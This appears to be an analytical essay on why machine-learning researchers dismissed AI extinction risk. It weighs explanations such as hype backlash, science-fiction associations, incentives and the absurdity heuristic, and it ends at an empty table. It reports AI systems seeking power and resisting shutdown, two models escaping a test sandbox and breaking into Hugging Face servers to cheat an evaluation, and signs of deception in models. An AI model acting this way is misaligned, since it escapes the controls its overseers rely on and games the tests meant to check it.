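# Why machine-learning researchers dismissed AI catastrophe risk: the explanations offered and the evidence for them

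## What researchers dismissed, and what an explanation of their error must show

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected machines to take control eventually. Yet for decades, many of the best-known researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, treated the risk as not worth serious attention. People who disagreed with them have offered explanations for their error, including embarrassment over earlier hype, the risk's resemblance to science fiction, and career and funding pressures. Testing those explanations requires knowing what the researchers rejected and what would have to be shown to explain their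 error.

### The risk claim

In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger set out the basic argument by analogy. Human intelligence let people outcompete other species for resources, and many of those species died out. AI systems could likewise take the resources that people need to survive. Krueger also described a less abstract route, in which AI displaces people from the economy and then uses its powers of manipulation to displace them from politics. He also mentioned the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running and commands more resources, so a very capable one might seek power and resist shutdown even though nobody built it to do so.

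An obvious objection is that AI is a tool and whoever uses it will stay in charge. Krueger replied that many people might gamble, and that some would switch on a system with a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and a 1 per cent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

None of this requires a machine that is conscious or hates people. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, summarised by ASIS International, calls systems "misaligned" when their goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and describes misalignment as making loss of control more likely. A small instance occurred in July 2026, when, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), two OpenAI models left the isolated environment in which the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing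 AI models. Nobody had ordered the break-in; the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. The risk claim concerns an irreversible loss of control, and one containable breach does not settle how likely that is.

### What dismissal looked like

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking also warned publicly about AI. Some AI researchers responded with irritation, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, dated 11 November 2014 on the robotics site Robohub, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. Brooks argued that recent advances let a machine sort pictures into cats and other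 things but gave it no intentions and no understanding of what a cat is. The Roomba, he wrote, could not tell a person from any other obstacle. He argued that a successfully malevolent machine would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He ended by calling worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time.

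Brooks cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' dates did not differ from those of non-experts, and he concluded that nobody knows and everyone guesses. That conclusion counts against his own "centuries" as much as against anyone's "decades". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which exists to work on this risk, replied in January 2015. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current technology, but described the wider debate as a referendum on what the word "AI" calls to mind. On this account, someone who tests edge-detection algorithms for a living is tempted to dismiss Bostrom and Hawking as naive technophobes. MIRI had a stake in the matter, but Brooks's text partly supports its account, because he argued against the idea of malevolent AI and the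 argument for the risk does not require malevolence. His point about missing capabilities, however, holds whatever the machine's motives.

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The earliest report of it is an interview with the news site Fusion, now available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. That copy is undated, but Hallie Siegel (2015) linked to the article from Robohub on 27 February 2015. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In hundreds of years, people may have colonised Mars and may be dying there from overpopulation and pollution, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or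 thousands of years, and he did not know how to work usefully on something so far off.

Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted a shorter version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This version sounds like ridicule and leaves out his reasons. He had given Fortune (2015) a technical reason the previous September. Most of the working technology was supervised learning, in which a program learns to map an input to a known answer, and he called that very narrow compared with the ways people learn. He kept to his conclusion when the technology changed. In a later interview, which OODA Loop summarised after ChatGPT had become widely known, he argued that warnings of extinction were overblown.

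A more collective statement came in September 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. Its first panel had seventeen members, including Brooks. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. The overview contrasted real AI with the frightening portrayals in films and novels, and added that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". The report covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and within those limits "not imminent" is a modest claim. But the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible has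 no time limit, and the panel gave no argument alongside it.

### Three attitudes under one word

These examples combine attitudes that a researcher can hold separately. One is to think the risk has a low probability, and the AI100 panel's remark about what is possible comes closest to that. A researcher who thinks so could still work on the problem full time, since someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2 per cent may well consider it one of the most important problems there are. From here on, "dismissal" means treating the risk as not worth serious attention. A low estimate can lead to dismissal but is not enough by itself.

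Other researchers held that the risk was too far off to matter now. Ng, for example, granted in his Mars remark that the problems there would one day be pressing. His position rests on two premises, that human-level AI is very distant and that nothing done today would help when it comes. Evidence for the first does not support the second, because a problem that takes decades to solve is a reason to start early. In a press article that the site gotcha! reposted, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the AI100 panel that AI was no imminent threat but questioned whether its outlook was too rosy. Others treated a distant date as evidence that there was no danger. When Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, polled senior AI researchers for MIT Technology Review (2016), he asked when they expected superintelligence and presented the answers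 as showing that experts saw no threat.

The remaining attitude is that the subject is unfit for serious discussion. The phrase "fear mongering" expresses it, and so does Brooks (2017), who wrote of "the hysteria" that AI is an existential threat and compared calls for regulating research to Chicken Little's cry that the sky is falling. A person can hold this view without estimating any probability, because it is a view about the topic and the people who raise it. Mistakes also last longer under this attitude than under the others, because researchers who think a claim improbable may still write a rebuttal that others can check, but they write none for a topic they consider beneath discussion.

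Each kind of dismissal would be an error for a different reason. A low estimate of the risk is mistaken if the evidence supports a higher one. Putting the problem off is mistaken if the technology arrives early or the remedy takes a long time. Refusing to discuss the subject can be a mistake even if the risk turns out to be tiny, provided the arguments deserved an answer.

By 2026 the attitudes had visibly diverged. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research topic alongside ordinary system evaluations, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes forecasters' numerical estimates for several kinds of AI harm. Yet ASIS International noted that the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* still disagreed about how likely loss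 of control was, and that some called it implausible. The tone changed even at AI100. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the emergence of risks "once seen as pure science fiction" among the main points of AI100's 2026 report, but it does not specify which risks, and they may not include extinction.

### Error theories

An error theory is an explanation of why a group of experts would reach a wrong conclusion, or the same conclusion whether or not it was true. The term comes from moral philosophy, where J. L. Mackie used it for his view that ordinary moral judgements are all false and that their falsity needs explaining. The second half of the definition matters more here. Like the reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, a conclusion that experts would reach either way is not evidence, though it may still be true.

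Expert agreement is normally good evidence because experts have more training and have seen more of the relevant facts, so an outsider who rejects it should be able to explain what the experts missed. Krueger wrote that he knew the arguments for the risk early on but assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he had concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical": researchers had narrowed their ambitions after several cycles of hype, took outsiders for ignorant, and often did not know the arguments themselves.

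An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much a theory of this kind can achieve. Suppose that, before hearing from any expert, a reader puts the probability that the risk is serious at 10 per cent, and that experts dismiss 90 per cent of false alarms and 30 per cent of real dangers. In 1,000 such situations, 100 contain a real danger and 900 a false alarm. The experts dismiss 30 of the real dangers and 810 of the false alarms. Of these 840 dismissed cases, 30 are real, so the experts' dismissal should lower the reader's probability from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent.

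If a bias makes the experts dismiss real dangers 80 per cent of the time, they dismiss 80 real dangers and, as before, 810 false alarms. Real dangers then make up about 9 per cent of their 890 dismissals. The table also includes a reader who thinks there is an even chance that the experts are biased, and a case in which the experts' verdict is unrelated to the truth.

| Invented assumption | Real dangers dismissed | False alarms dismissed | Probability of serious risk after dismissal |
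|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without the bias | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Even chance that the bias is at work | 55% | 90% | 6.4% |
| Bias certainly at work | 80% | 90% | 9.0% |
| Verdict unconnected with the truth | 90% | 90% | 10% |

If the error theory succeeds completely, the reader returns to her starting estimate of 10 per cent. The theory weakens the experts' testimony but does not show that their conclusion was false. Their dismissal would justify an estimate above 10 per cent only if they dismissed real dangers more often than false alarms. A habit of rejecting whatever sounds like science fiction would not have that effect, because it would lead them to reject false alarms too. Any further argument for the risk has to rest on evidence about the risk itself.

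A thousand researchers who dismissed the risk would provide far stronger evidence than one if each had examined the question separately. But if they all took their attitude from the same training and professional folklore, their agreement adds little to the first researcher's verdict.

### Why the evidence must be independent

Moving from the top row of the table towards the third requires evidence that the bias exists, and inferring the bias from the dismissal itself assumes that the danger is real. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that two readers each start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the experts have the bias. One is certain that the danger is real. When she learns that the experts dismissed it, she should raise her probability of bias to about 73 per cent, because biased experts dismiss real dangers much more often than unbiased ones do. The other is certain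 that it is a false alarm, and he should stay at 50 per cent, because biased and unbiased experts dismiss false alarms equally often. Her evidence of bias depends entirely on her belief about the danger, so she cannot use it to defend that belief against him.

Evidence for an error theory is independent if it does not assume the experts were wrong, so readers who think they were wrong and readers who don't can both accept it. A letter in which a researcher admits avoiding the subject to protect a grant would qualify, as would an experiment in which people rate the same argument lower when it reminds them of a film. Krueger's diagnosis does not qualify as it stands, because he was already convinced of the risk when he made it, but parts of it can be checked independently. For example, a survey can establish whether researchers had met the arguments without anyone deciding whether the arguments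 are good.

### Two challenges to the search for an explanation

One challenge is that most researchers may never have dismissed the risk. Brooks and Ng were prominent men speaking to the public, and the AI100 panel included scholars of law and economics as well as AI researchers. The Fusion article also mentioned Demis Hassabis, a researcher with a different outlook who had made an ethics board a condition of Google's purchase of his company, DeepMind. Only surveys can establish whether most researchers disagreed with spokesmen like Brooks and Ng. If they did, an explanation must show how a vocal minority came to be seen as representing the field.

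The researchers who dismissed the risk may also have been right, or at least reasonable given what they knew. Ng told Fusion that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred from this that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. Ng was arguing from evidence, and a theory of bias that ignores such arguments would count reasoned judgments as bias.

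Some insiders now concede a related mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced a talk by Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the 2026 panel, on questions that included why the field's own insiders underestimated how far they could get by scaling the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, with more data and computing power. This mistake about what AI would be able to do weakens the case for waiting more than the case that catastrophe is improbable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, goes further. He told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article cites early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models. Someone who finds the risk negligible can accept all of this and still deny that such behaviour leads to catastrophe.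 If that person is right, dismissing the risk was not an error, though we still wouldn't know whether the researchers would have noticed a real danger.

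## The explanations offered and what each predicts

Whether these researchers would have noticed a real danger depends on why they dismissed the risk. Five proposed explanations attribute the dismissal to bias: a backlash against hype, the risk's resemblance to science fiction, incentives, a research culture that trusts experiments over arguments, and the absurdity heuristic (the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds bizarre). Two rival explanations don't assume bias. Researchers may never have encountered the arguments, or they may have sincerely expected human-level AI to be so distant that the question could wait.

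All of these explanations are consistent with prominent researchers having dismissed the risk, so the dismissal alone can't show which is right. They predict different things about who would have dismissed it most readily, when and in what words they would have done so, and what would have changed their minds.

### Backlash against hype

AI research has gone through two "winters", usually dated to the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s, when the field lost funding and reputation because its promises had failed. According to the hype-backlash explanation, this taught researchers to stop making claims about human-level machines, to discourage their students from making them, and to regard anyone who did as a salesman or a crank. Warnings about superhuman AI assume that it is achievable, so on this account they reminded researchers of the old promises and met the same scorn.

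Bostrom gave an early version of this explanation in *Superintelligence*. He said mainstream researchers were reluctant to admit to grand ambitions because of the field's history. He quoted Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI since its early decades and complained that his colleagues' conservatism had shifted effort from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, to "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought.

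Nilsson's complaint was about ambition, and Krueger extended it to danger. Krueger wrote that by 2012, several cycles of hype had led most researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded and to settle on specific tasks such as autonomous driving. People who no longer ask whether they will succeed have little reason to ask whether success would be dangerous. This explains why researchers would ignore the risk better than it explains why they would scorn it. A researcher can work on lane-keeping for twenty years without holding any opinion about superintelligence, so evidence that the field narrowed its goals does not show that researchers became averse to the subject.

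In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) offered a related explanation that does not depend on AI winters. He argued that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, were reacting to present-day hype by playing down what their systems could do. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test to mislead machines but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. A 2019 system scored 69 on that version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

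Bowman also drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference, and none of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019. He gave innocent reasons for the delay: careful analysis takes time, and researchers like to work on older models whose behaviour they can reproduce. But readers of these papers end up comparing the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. The sample is small and comes from one subfield, and it is evidence of a lag in knowledge rather than of an attitude to catastrophe. Bowman connected the two by arguing that a field that misjudges its present systems will fail to anticipate dangerous ones. He cited Ng's Mars remark as an example of the complacency he feared.

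Bowman's paper also suggests why the habit might last. Reviewers already object to exaggerated claims of success, but he had to ask them to apply the same standards to claims of failure. If reviewers punish only exaggerated success, careful authors will tend to exaggerate failure. Bowman allowed that some of the suspicion was rational, because good benchmark scores had so often led to disappointment. That part of the suspicion doesn't need to be explained as an error.

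If memories of AI winters led researchers to dismiss the risk, dismissal should have been rare before the mid-1970s and most common among those whose careers a winter disrupted. The early years count as evidence only if researchers had heard of the risk by then. Bowman's version predicts dismissal among young researchers too, particularly in subfields that attract publicity. On either version, researchers who dismiss the risk should object to exaggerated claims about capabilities and be equally skeptical of promises that AI will cure every disease. A long run of technical success should make them less dismissive, because they have less reason to police claims about AI when the field delivers what it promises.

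### Science fiction and outside messengers

Most people had seen a robot uprising in a film before they heard an argument about one. According to the science-fiction explanation, researchers matched the argument to the film and rejected both. MIRI described an urge to force new information into old patterns, and thought the same urge tempted people who knew AI from dystopian stories to see AI researchers as mad scientists. MIRI thought that neither Brooks nor John Searle, a philosopher who had reviewed *Superintelligence*, said much that addressed Bostrom's arguments.

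The terms critics used give this explanation some initial support. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of names for the worry or the people who held it, including "Terminator-like fantasies" and "Frankenstein complex". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes the risk is grave, was collecting insults, so his list can't show how often researchers talked this way. A reference to a film also proves little by itself, because someone may reject an argument on technical grounds and mention the film as a joke.

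Krueger's essay also gives a separate explanation that often accompanies this one, that researchers took the people raising the alarm for ignorant outsiders. No scientist can examine every alarming claim from the public, and credentials are a quick way to decide which to read. This filter fails when an outsider has a good argument, or when an insider's warning becomes attached to an outsider's name. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that Hawking issued his 2014 warning with Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Anyone who dismissed it as the warning of a physicist writing outside his field overlooked Russell, a prominent AI researcher.

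Researchers' reactions to an insider who makes the same claim can distinguish the two mechanisms. If researchers dismissed Hawking's claim because he lacked credentials in the field, they should listen to a respected colleague who says the same thing. If they dismissed it because it resembled fiction, they should make the same jokes about the colleague's claim. They should also take a scenario that resembles no film, such as the gradual economic and political displacement that Krueger described, more seriously than one with robots in it. Their dismissals should focus on common film themes, such as malice, consciousness and metal bodies.

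Films about murderous machines might be expected to raise people's estimates of the risk, which is a difficulty for the explanation that films led researchers to dismiss it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations that year, and another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and such a suspension would also occur. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. The detailed story had made the outcome seem more likely. Anyone who blames films for researchers' dismissal has to explain why they had the opposite effect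 on researchers. Specialists may find it embarrassing to share a worry with a film, but that is a concern about reputation and belongs with the explanations based on incentives.

### Money, standing and self-image

In Yampolskiy's version of the incentive explanation, people whose careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He added that they reasonably fear what a concession might bring, from extra safety costs to a moratorium or a ban. He compared them with tobacco and oil companies. Because everyone now knows that tobacco is deadly, the comparison assumes that AI is dangerous too, which an error theory has to establish independently. But the incentive explanation doesn't depend on the comparison, and it covers three motives, which lead to different predictions.

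If financial interest explains the dismissal, it should be most common among people with the most to lose from regulation, such as company founders and employees with shares, and they should become more vocal when regulation looks likely. Their dismissal should fade when they leave the industry, or when concern about the risk begins to attract money. It already did by 2021, when Bowman noted that a single foundation had put more than $200 million into research on catastrophic risks from advanced machine learning.

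Career standing depends on colleagues' opinions, so a doctoral student who needs a reference has more to fear from seeming a crank than a tenured professor does, even if neither owns any shares. If this version is right, young researchers without secure jobs should say the least about the risk, retired researchers should speak most freely, and one eminent researcher who becomes concerned should prompt many others to speak up.

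Another explanation is that researchers dismiss the risk to protect their self-image. Yampolskiy quoted the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggested that superintelligence threatens people's sense of worth because it would outperform them, and that this could lead some to reject information about it even when the information is true. A simpler version is that people don't like to think their life's work endangers everyone they know. Neither version depends on pressure from employers or colleagues, so both predict that researchers will still dismiss the risk after they have retired and sold their shares. Baum also thought that people accept threatening information more easily if their self-worth has first been affirmed. If so, researchers should respond better to a warning that presents them as able to solve the problem than to one that blames them for it.

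Money and standing can each affect what researchers believe or only what they say. If they change beliefs, the effect should appear in anonymous answers as well as public ones. Researchers should sound more worried in anonymous surveys than in public if only their speech is affected. Many of them would then mistake their colleagues' public confidence for private belief and think that they alone were worried, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Self-image should affect mainly belief, since people protecting their opinion of themselves have no reason to answer differently in private.

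Yampolskiy reported that after a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI appeared, senior researchers contacted its authors with concerns about how publishing such work might affect the development and funding of AI research. He named nobody, however, and he is an advocate, so his account is a lead to follow up. Private letters or grant records would be stronger evidence.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) describes how technical audiences react to the risk, in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. Some people deny the problem and offer reasons why it cannot be real. Others deflect, accepting the problem but saying that it is unsolvable, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it. Still others propose an instant solution. Russell thought that some of the reasons for denial "might charitably be described as wishful thinking" and that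 others were more substantial. The distinction between denial and deflection corresponds roughly to the one between belief and speech, since a person who says the subject is best left alone may still believe the danger exists. Russell also stressed how fast the objections came. A quick objection may mean that the listener settled on the conclusion first and found a reason afterwards, or that an expert recognised a familiar flaw.

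The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern, but so does the possibility that people who work in AI know more about it. Comparing researchers with the public therefore cannot test the incentive explanation. A better comparison would hold expertise fixed while incentives change, for example by following the same researchers before and after they leave a company.

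### A culture that trusts experiments

The empirical-culture explanation is that machine-learning researchers discounted arguments for the risk because they were the wrong type of argument, regardless of their quality. Researchers in the field usually earn their colleagues' attention with a measured result that others can reproduce, and an argument about a system that nobody has built does not provide one.

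Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the divide in 2022 as between an "engineering" and a "philosophy" approach to the safety of future systems. Engineers start with faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start with the limiting case of a very advanced system and reason about it through thought experiments. The best known is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as it can and ends up consuming everything people need to live. Steinhardt estimated that the median machine-learning researcher had about zero per cent sympathy for the philosophical approach.

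He had started closer to the engineering view himself, but he came to think that it undermines its own conclusion. Experiments in the field had shown that systems acquire new kinds of behaviour as they grow larger. Someone who takes that finding seriously should expect future systems to fail in ways that present ones do not, and some of those failures may appear too quickly for anyone to wait and observe them. He also thought that the philosophers underrated data and that researchers could learn a good deal about later systems from experiments on current ones. Both camps already agreed that badly specified objectives were a growing problem, engineers because of recommender systems and philosophers because of general arguments. A researcher could therefore work on misaligned objectives for years and still consider extinction far-fetched.

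The demand for experiments also can't be fully met in this case because, as Krueger pointed out, no safe experiment can definitively establish whether an AI system would kill everyone. In the online version of his essay, *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), he conceded that the risk is more speculative than a problem like bias in current systems. He concluded that it needed public discussion, whereas a strict experimentalist would set it aside.

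That refusal has a respectable defence. Bowman wrote that none of the main arguments for catastrophe was conclusive, but that as far as he knew all had resisted straightforward attempts to falsify them. An argument can survive such attempts because it is right, or because it predicts nothing that anyone could check. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) took the latter view of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They said they had looked in the book for evidence to match its title and had not found it. The explanations overlap here, because the three founded a company whose critics accuse it of endangering the world, so the incentive explanation would also have predicted their essay. The unfamiliarity explanation would not have predicted it, since they had engaged with the book.

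If the culture is responsible, experimentalists should dismiss the risk more than theorists or philosophers do, and their objections should amount to a request for evidence. A laboratory result in which a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off should change more minds than another book of arguments, even if the researcher who reports it is unknown. Experimentalists should also be unimpressed by speculative promises of abundance.

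### The absurdity heuristic

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the absurdity heuristic in blog posts in September 2007. He presented it as the reverse of a habit psychologists had already documented, judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type. His 2008 chapter describes the standard demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of these students, 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which is logically impossible. By the same reasoning, people should find a claim improbable when it resembles nothing in their experience, as is the case with a thinking machine that destroys humanity.

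The absurdity heuristic usually works. Someone who reports that an egg unscrambled itself is mistaken or lying, and nobody needs to investigate. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes Yudkowsky on three circumstances in which the heuristic becomes a bias. People may have a deeper theory that contradicts appearances, as when physics predicts that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. They may ignore abstract evidence because its conclusion sounds silly. Or they may apply the heuristic to something whose surface appearance keeps changing, such as the future. Yudkowsky recalled that the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge in 1913 for telling investors that he would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

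A summary of another 2007 post, *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, adds two reasons why people do not learn from such cases. Hindsight makes past changes look obvious, and the changes people easily recall limit how large a change they can imagine. In the 2008 chapter's example of that limit, people on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. When engineers build dams, floods become rarer, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage rises. By analogy, a researcher whose robots have only failed harmlessly might take harmless failure as the limit of what AI can do. The analogy also suggests that a series of small, contained accidents could reassure people as easily as alarm them.

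Yudkowsky claimed that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" about the future than to trust their sense of the absurd. That goes too far unless absurd-sounding predictions come true quite often. Under a standard scoring rule, forecasters lose points according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1 per cent chance does worse than one who gives each a 50 per cent chance only if more than about 15 per cent of them come true. We can't estimate the true percentage from famous cases like de Forest's, because people remember the strange predictions that succeeded and forget the many that failed. If one in ten comes true, the forecaster who says 1 per cent beats the one who says 50 but clearly loses to one who says 10. So the fact that a prediction sounds absurd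 can be evidence against it, but falls well short of justifying a refusal to examine it.

Writers soon applied the idea to AI. GOOD, an online magazine, argued that the heuristic evolved on the plains of Africa tens of thousands of years ago and so is unreliable in discussions of AI's future. But that reasoning would make the heuristic unreliable for everyone on most modern subjects, so it cannot explain why specialists in particular would be wrong about AI.

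The absurdity heuristic predicts that people reject the risk before engaging with the argument for it, so those who dismissed it for this reason should be unable to state that argument. They should laugh as readily at the idea that machines could make people immortal as at the idea that machines could wipe them out. Because everyone uses the heuristic, people with no stake in AI and no memory of the AI winters should laugh too. Krueger opened his essay with such a case. At a White House briefing in 2023, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter at a question about whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill literally everyone on Earth. Repetition should weaken the reaction even without new evidence, because a claim stops sounding bizarre when respectable people make it regularly.

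Astral Codex Ten rejected the idea that colleagues can be expected to correct a researcher who stops thinking too early, on the grounds that this amounts to hoping other people are less lazy. Colleagues are even less likely to correct the researcher when everyone in the department laughs at the same things.

### Two rivals: unfamiliarity and long timelines

According to the unfamiliarity explanation, the ignorance of the arguments that Krueger noticed among researchers is enough to explain why they dismissed the risk. Machine-learning courses did not cover the subject, and Bowman noted in 2021 that people who studied long-term AI risk had little contact with those who worked on language, although the former had begun to focus on language models. A researcher in this position has come across the conclusion, probably in a newspaper, without the reasons for it, and has no bias to overcome.

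*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this in a survey of 111 AI experts. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term is the usual name for the argument about power-seeking that Krueger mentioned. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concluded that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining the concepts.

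The association could equally run the other way, since people who are worried read about the subject. About 9 per cent of the sample worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, and they would know the vocabulary from their work. People who don't know a term may also still understand the idea. Many who have never heard of instrumental convergence could work out that a machine cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off.

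The unfamiliarity explanation predicts that few researchers who know the argument well will dismiss it. It also predicts that a clear account of the argument will change minds by itself, without a demonstration or an endorsement from someone famous. But researchers may have been unfamiliar with the arguments because they found the topic absurd or feared being seen reading about it. Unfamiliarity would then be a step in one of the other explanations, and evidence that researchers did not know the arguments would not show why they had not learned them.

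According to the long-timelines account, nothing went wrong. Researchers looked at systems that could barely tell a cat from a dog, concluded human-level AI was many decades or centuries away, and spent their time on other things. Before 2012, Krueger himself did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86.

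Like Ng's Mars remark, that statement combines a distant date with the judgement that nothing need be done yet, so a late forecast alone does not lead to dismissal. A forecast of full human equality also does not predict when danger might begin. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, pointed out that the first machine to match people at everything may surpass them in many ways.

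If researchers dismissed the risk because they thought human-level AI was far off, their level of concern should depend on their own forecasts. Those who expected it soon should have worried, even if they disliked science fiction and owned shares in an AI company. Their concern should also grow when their forecasts shorten. As with unfamiliarity, the backlash against hype could be an underlying cause, since a field that had learned to distrust grand claims might settle on distant dates for that reason, even if its researchers sincerely believed them.

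### Yampolskiy's catalogue

Yampolskiy tried to gather such causes in a 2021 paper. Besides ignorance of the literature and conflicts of interest, he listed a lack of any relevant expertise, expertise in the wrong branch of AI, a professional habit of scepticism, and familiarity with only a weak version of the argument. He also mentioned optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad outcomes happen to other people.

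Two of these explanations make further predictions. The first is that researchers have the wrong expertise. As he observed, being an expert on cement does not make someone an expert on where to put the emergency exits. If this explanation is right, attitudes should vary with specialism, and people who study how systems fail, such as security engineers, should worry more than people who make image classifiers more accurate. The second is that researchers knew only a weak version of the argument. If so, they should be able to state an argument when asked, but it should be about malevolent robots. A stronger version should then change their minds, even though the subject is not new to them.

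His entry on professional sceptics is less convincing. He quoted Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objected that doomsday scenarios require a long chain of events and fail if any one of them doesn't happen. Shermer was giving a reason, and the arithmetic supports it. Seven independent steps that are each 90 per cent likely all occur only about 48 per cent of the time, and as Yudkowsky noted, people tend to overestimate the probability of such chains. Yudkowsky replied that extinction could come by many alternative routes. If there are seven independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the probability that at least one does is about 52 per cent. Judging whether AI catastrophe is more like the chain or the set of routes requires looking at AI rather than at Shermer's profession.

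Yampolskiy's catalogue also excludes too many people. It gives a reason to discount people outside AI, who lack expertise, and most people inside it, who have the wrong expertise or a conflict of interest. That leaves the safety researchers, many of whom chose their work because they were already worried. Yampolskiy made this worse by defining "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He did add that sceptics are intelligent and ethical, and that doubt about future superintelligence deserves the milder word "skepticism" because nobody can yet test such systems. His list is a good set of hypotheses, but it provides little evidence that any of them is true.

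One objection in Krueger's survey is that most AI researchers are not worried, which he had once found reassuring. Whatever first led some researchers to dismiss the risk, others could then dismiss it because the first group had. Counting the researchers who dismissed the risk would therefore make any of the explanations look stronger than it was for any one researcher.

### Where the predictions coincide

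At least three of the explanations predict that a striking technical success, such as a program that converses fluently, would change researchers' minds. Such a success weakens the reason for modesty that researchers took from the AI winters, makes advanced AI seem closer, and gives experimentalists something to examine. A shift in opinion afterward is therefore not evidence for one of these explanations over the others. A similar problem arises when an eminent researcher comes to take the risk seriously, because this gives the worry a messenger from inside the field, makes worrying safer for other people's careers, and makes the claim sound less absurd.

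Researchers' attitudes to utopian promises help distinguish the explanations. Hype backlash, empirical culture and the absurdity heuristic all predict hostility to such promises, while a researcher motivated by money should welcome them because they attract investors. Comparing public with anonymous answers also helps, mainly to test the career-standing explanation, but also the money explanation if money affects what researchers say. The table divides the hype, science-fiction and incentive explanations into their mechanisms, and its last column gives the most important overlap for each.

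| Explanation | Who should dismiss the risk most | When, or in what form | What should change their minds | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
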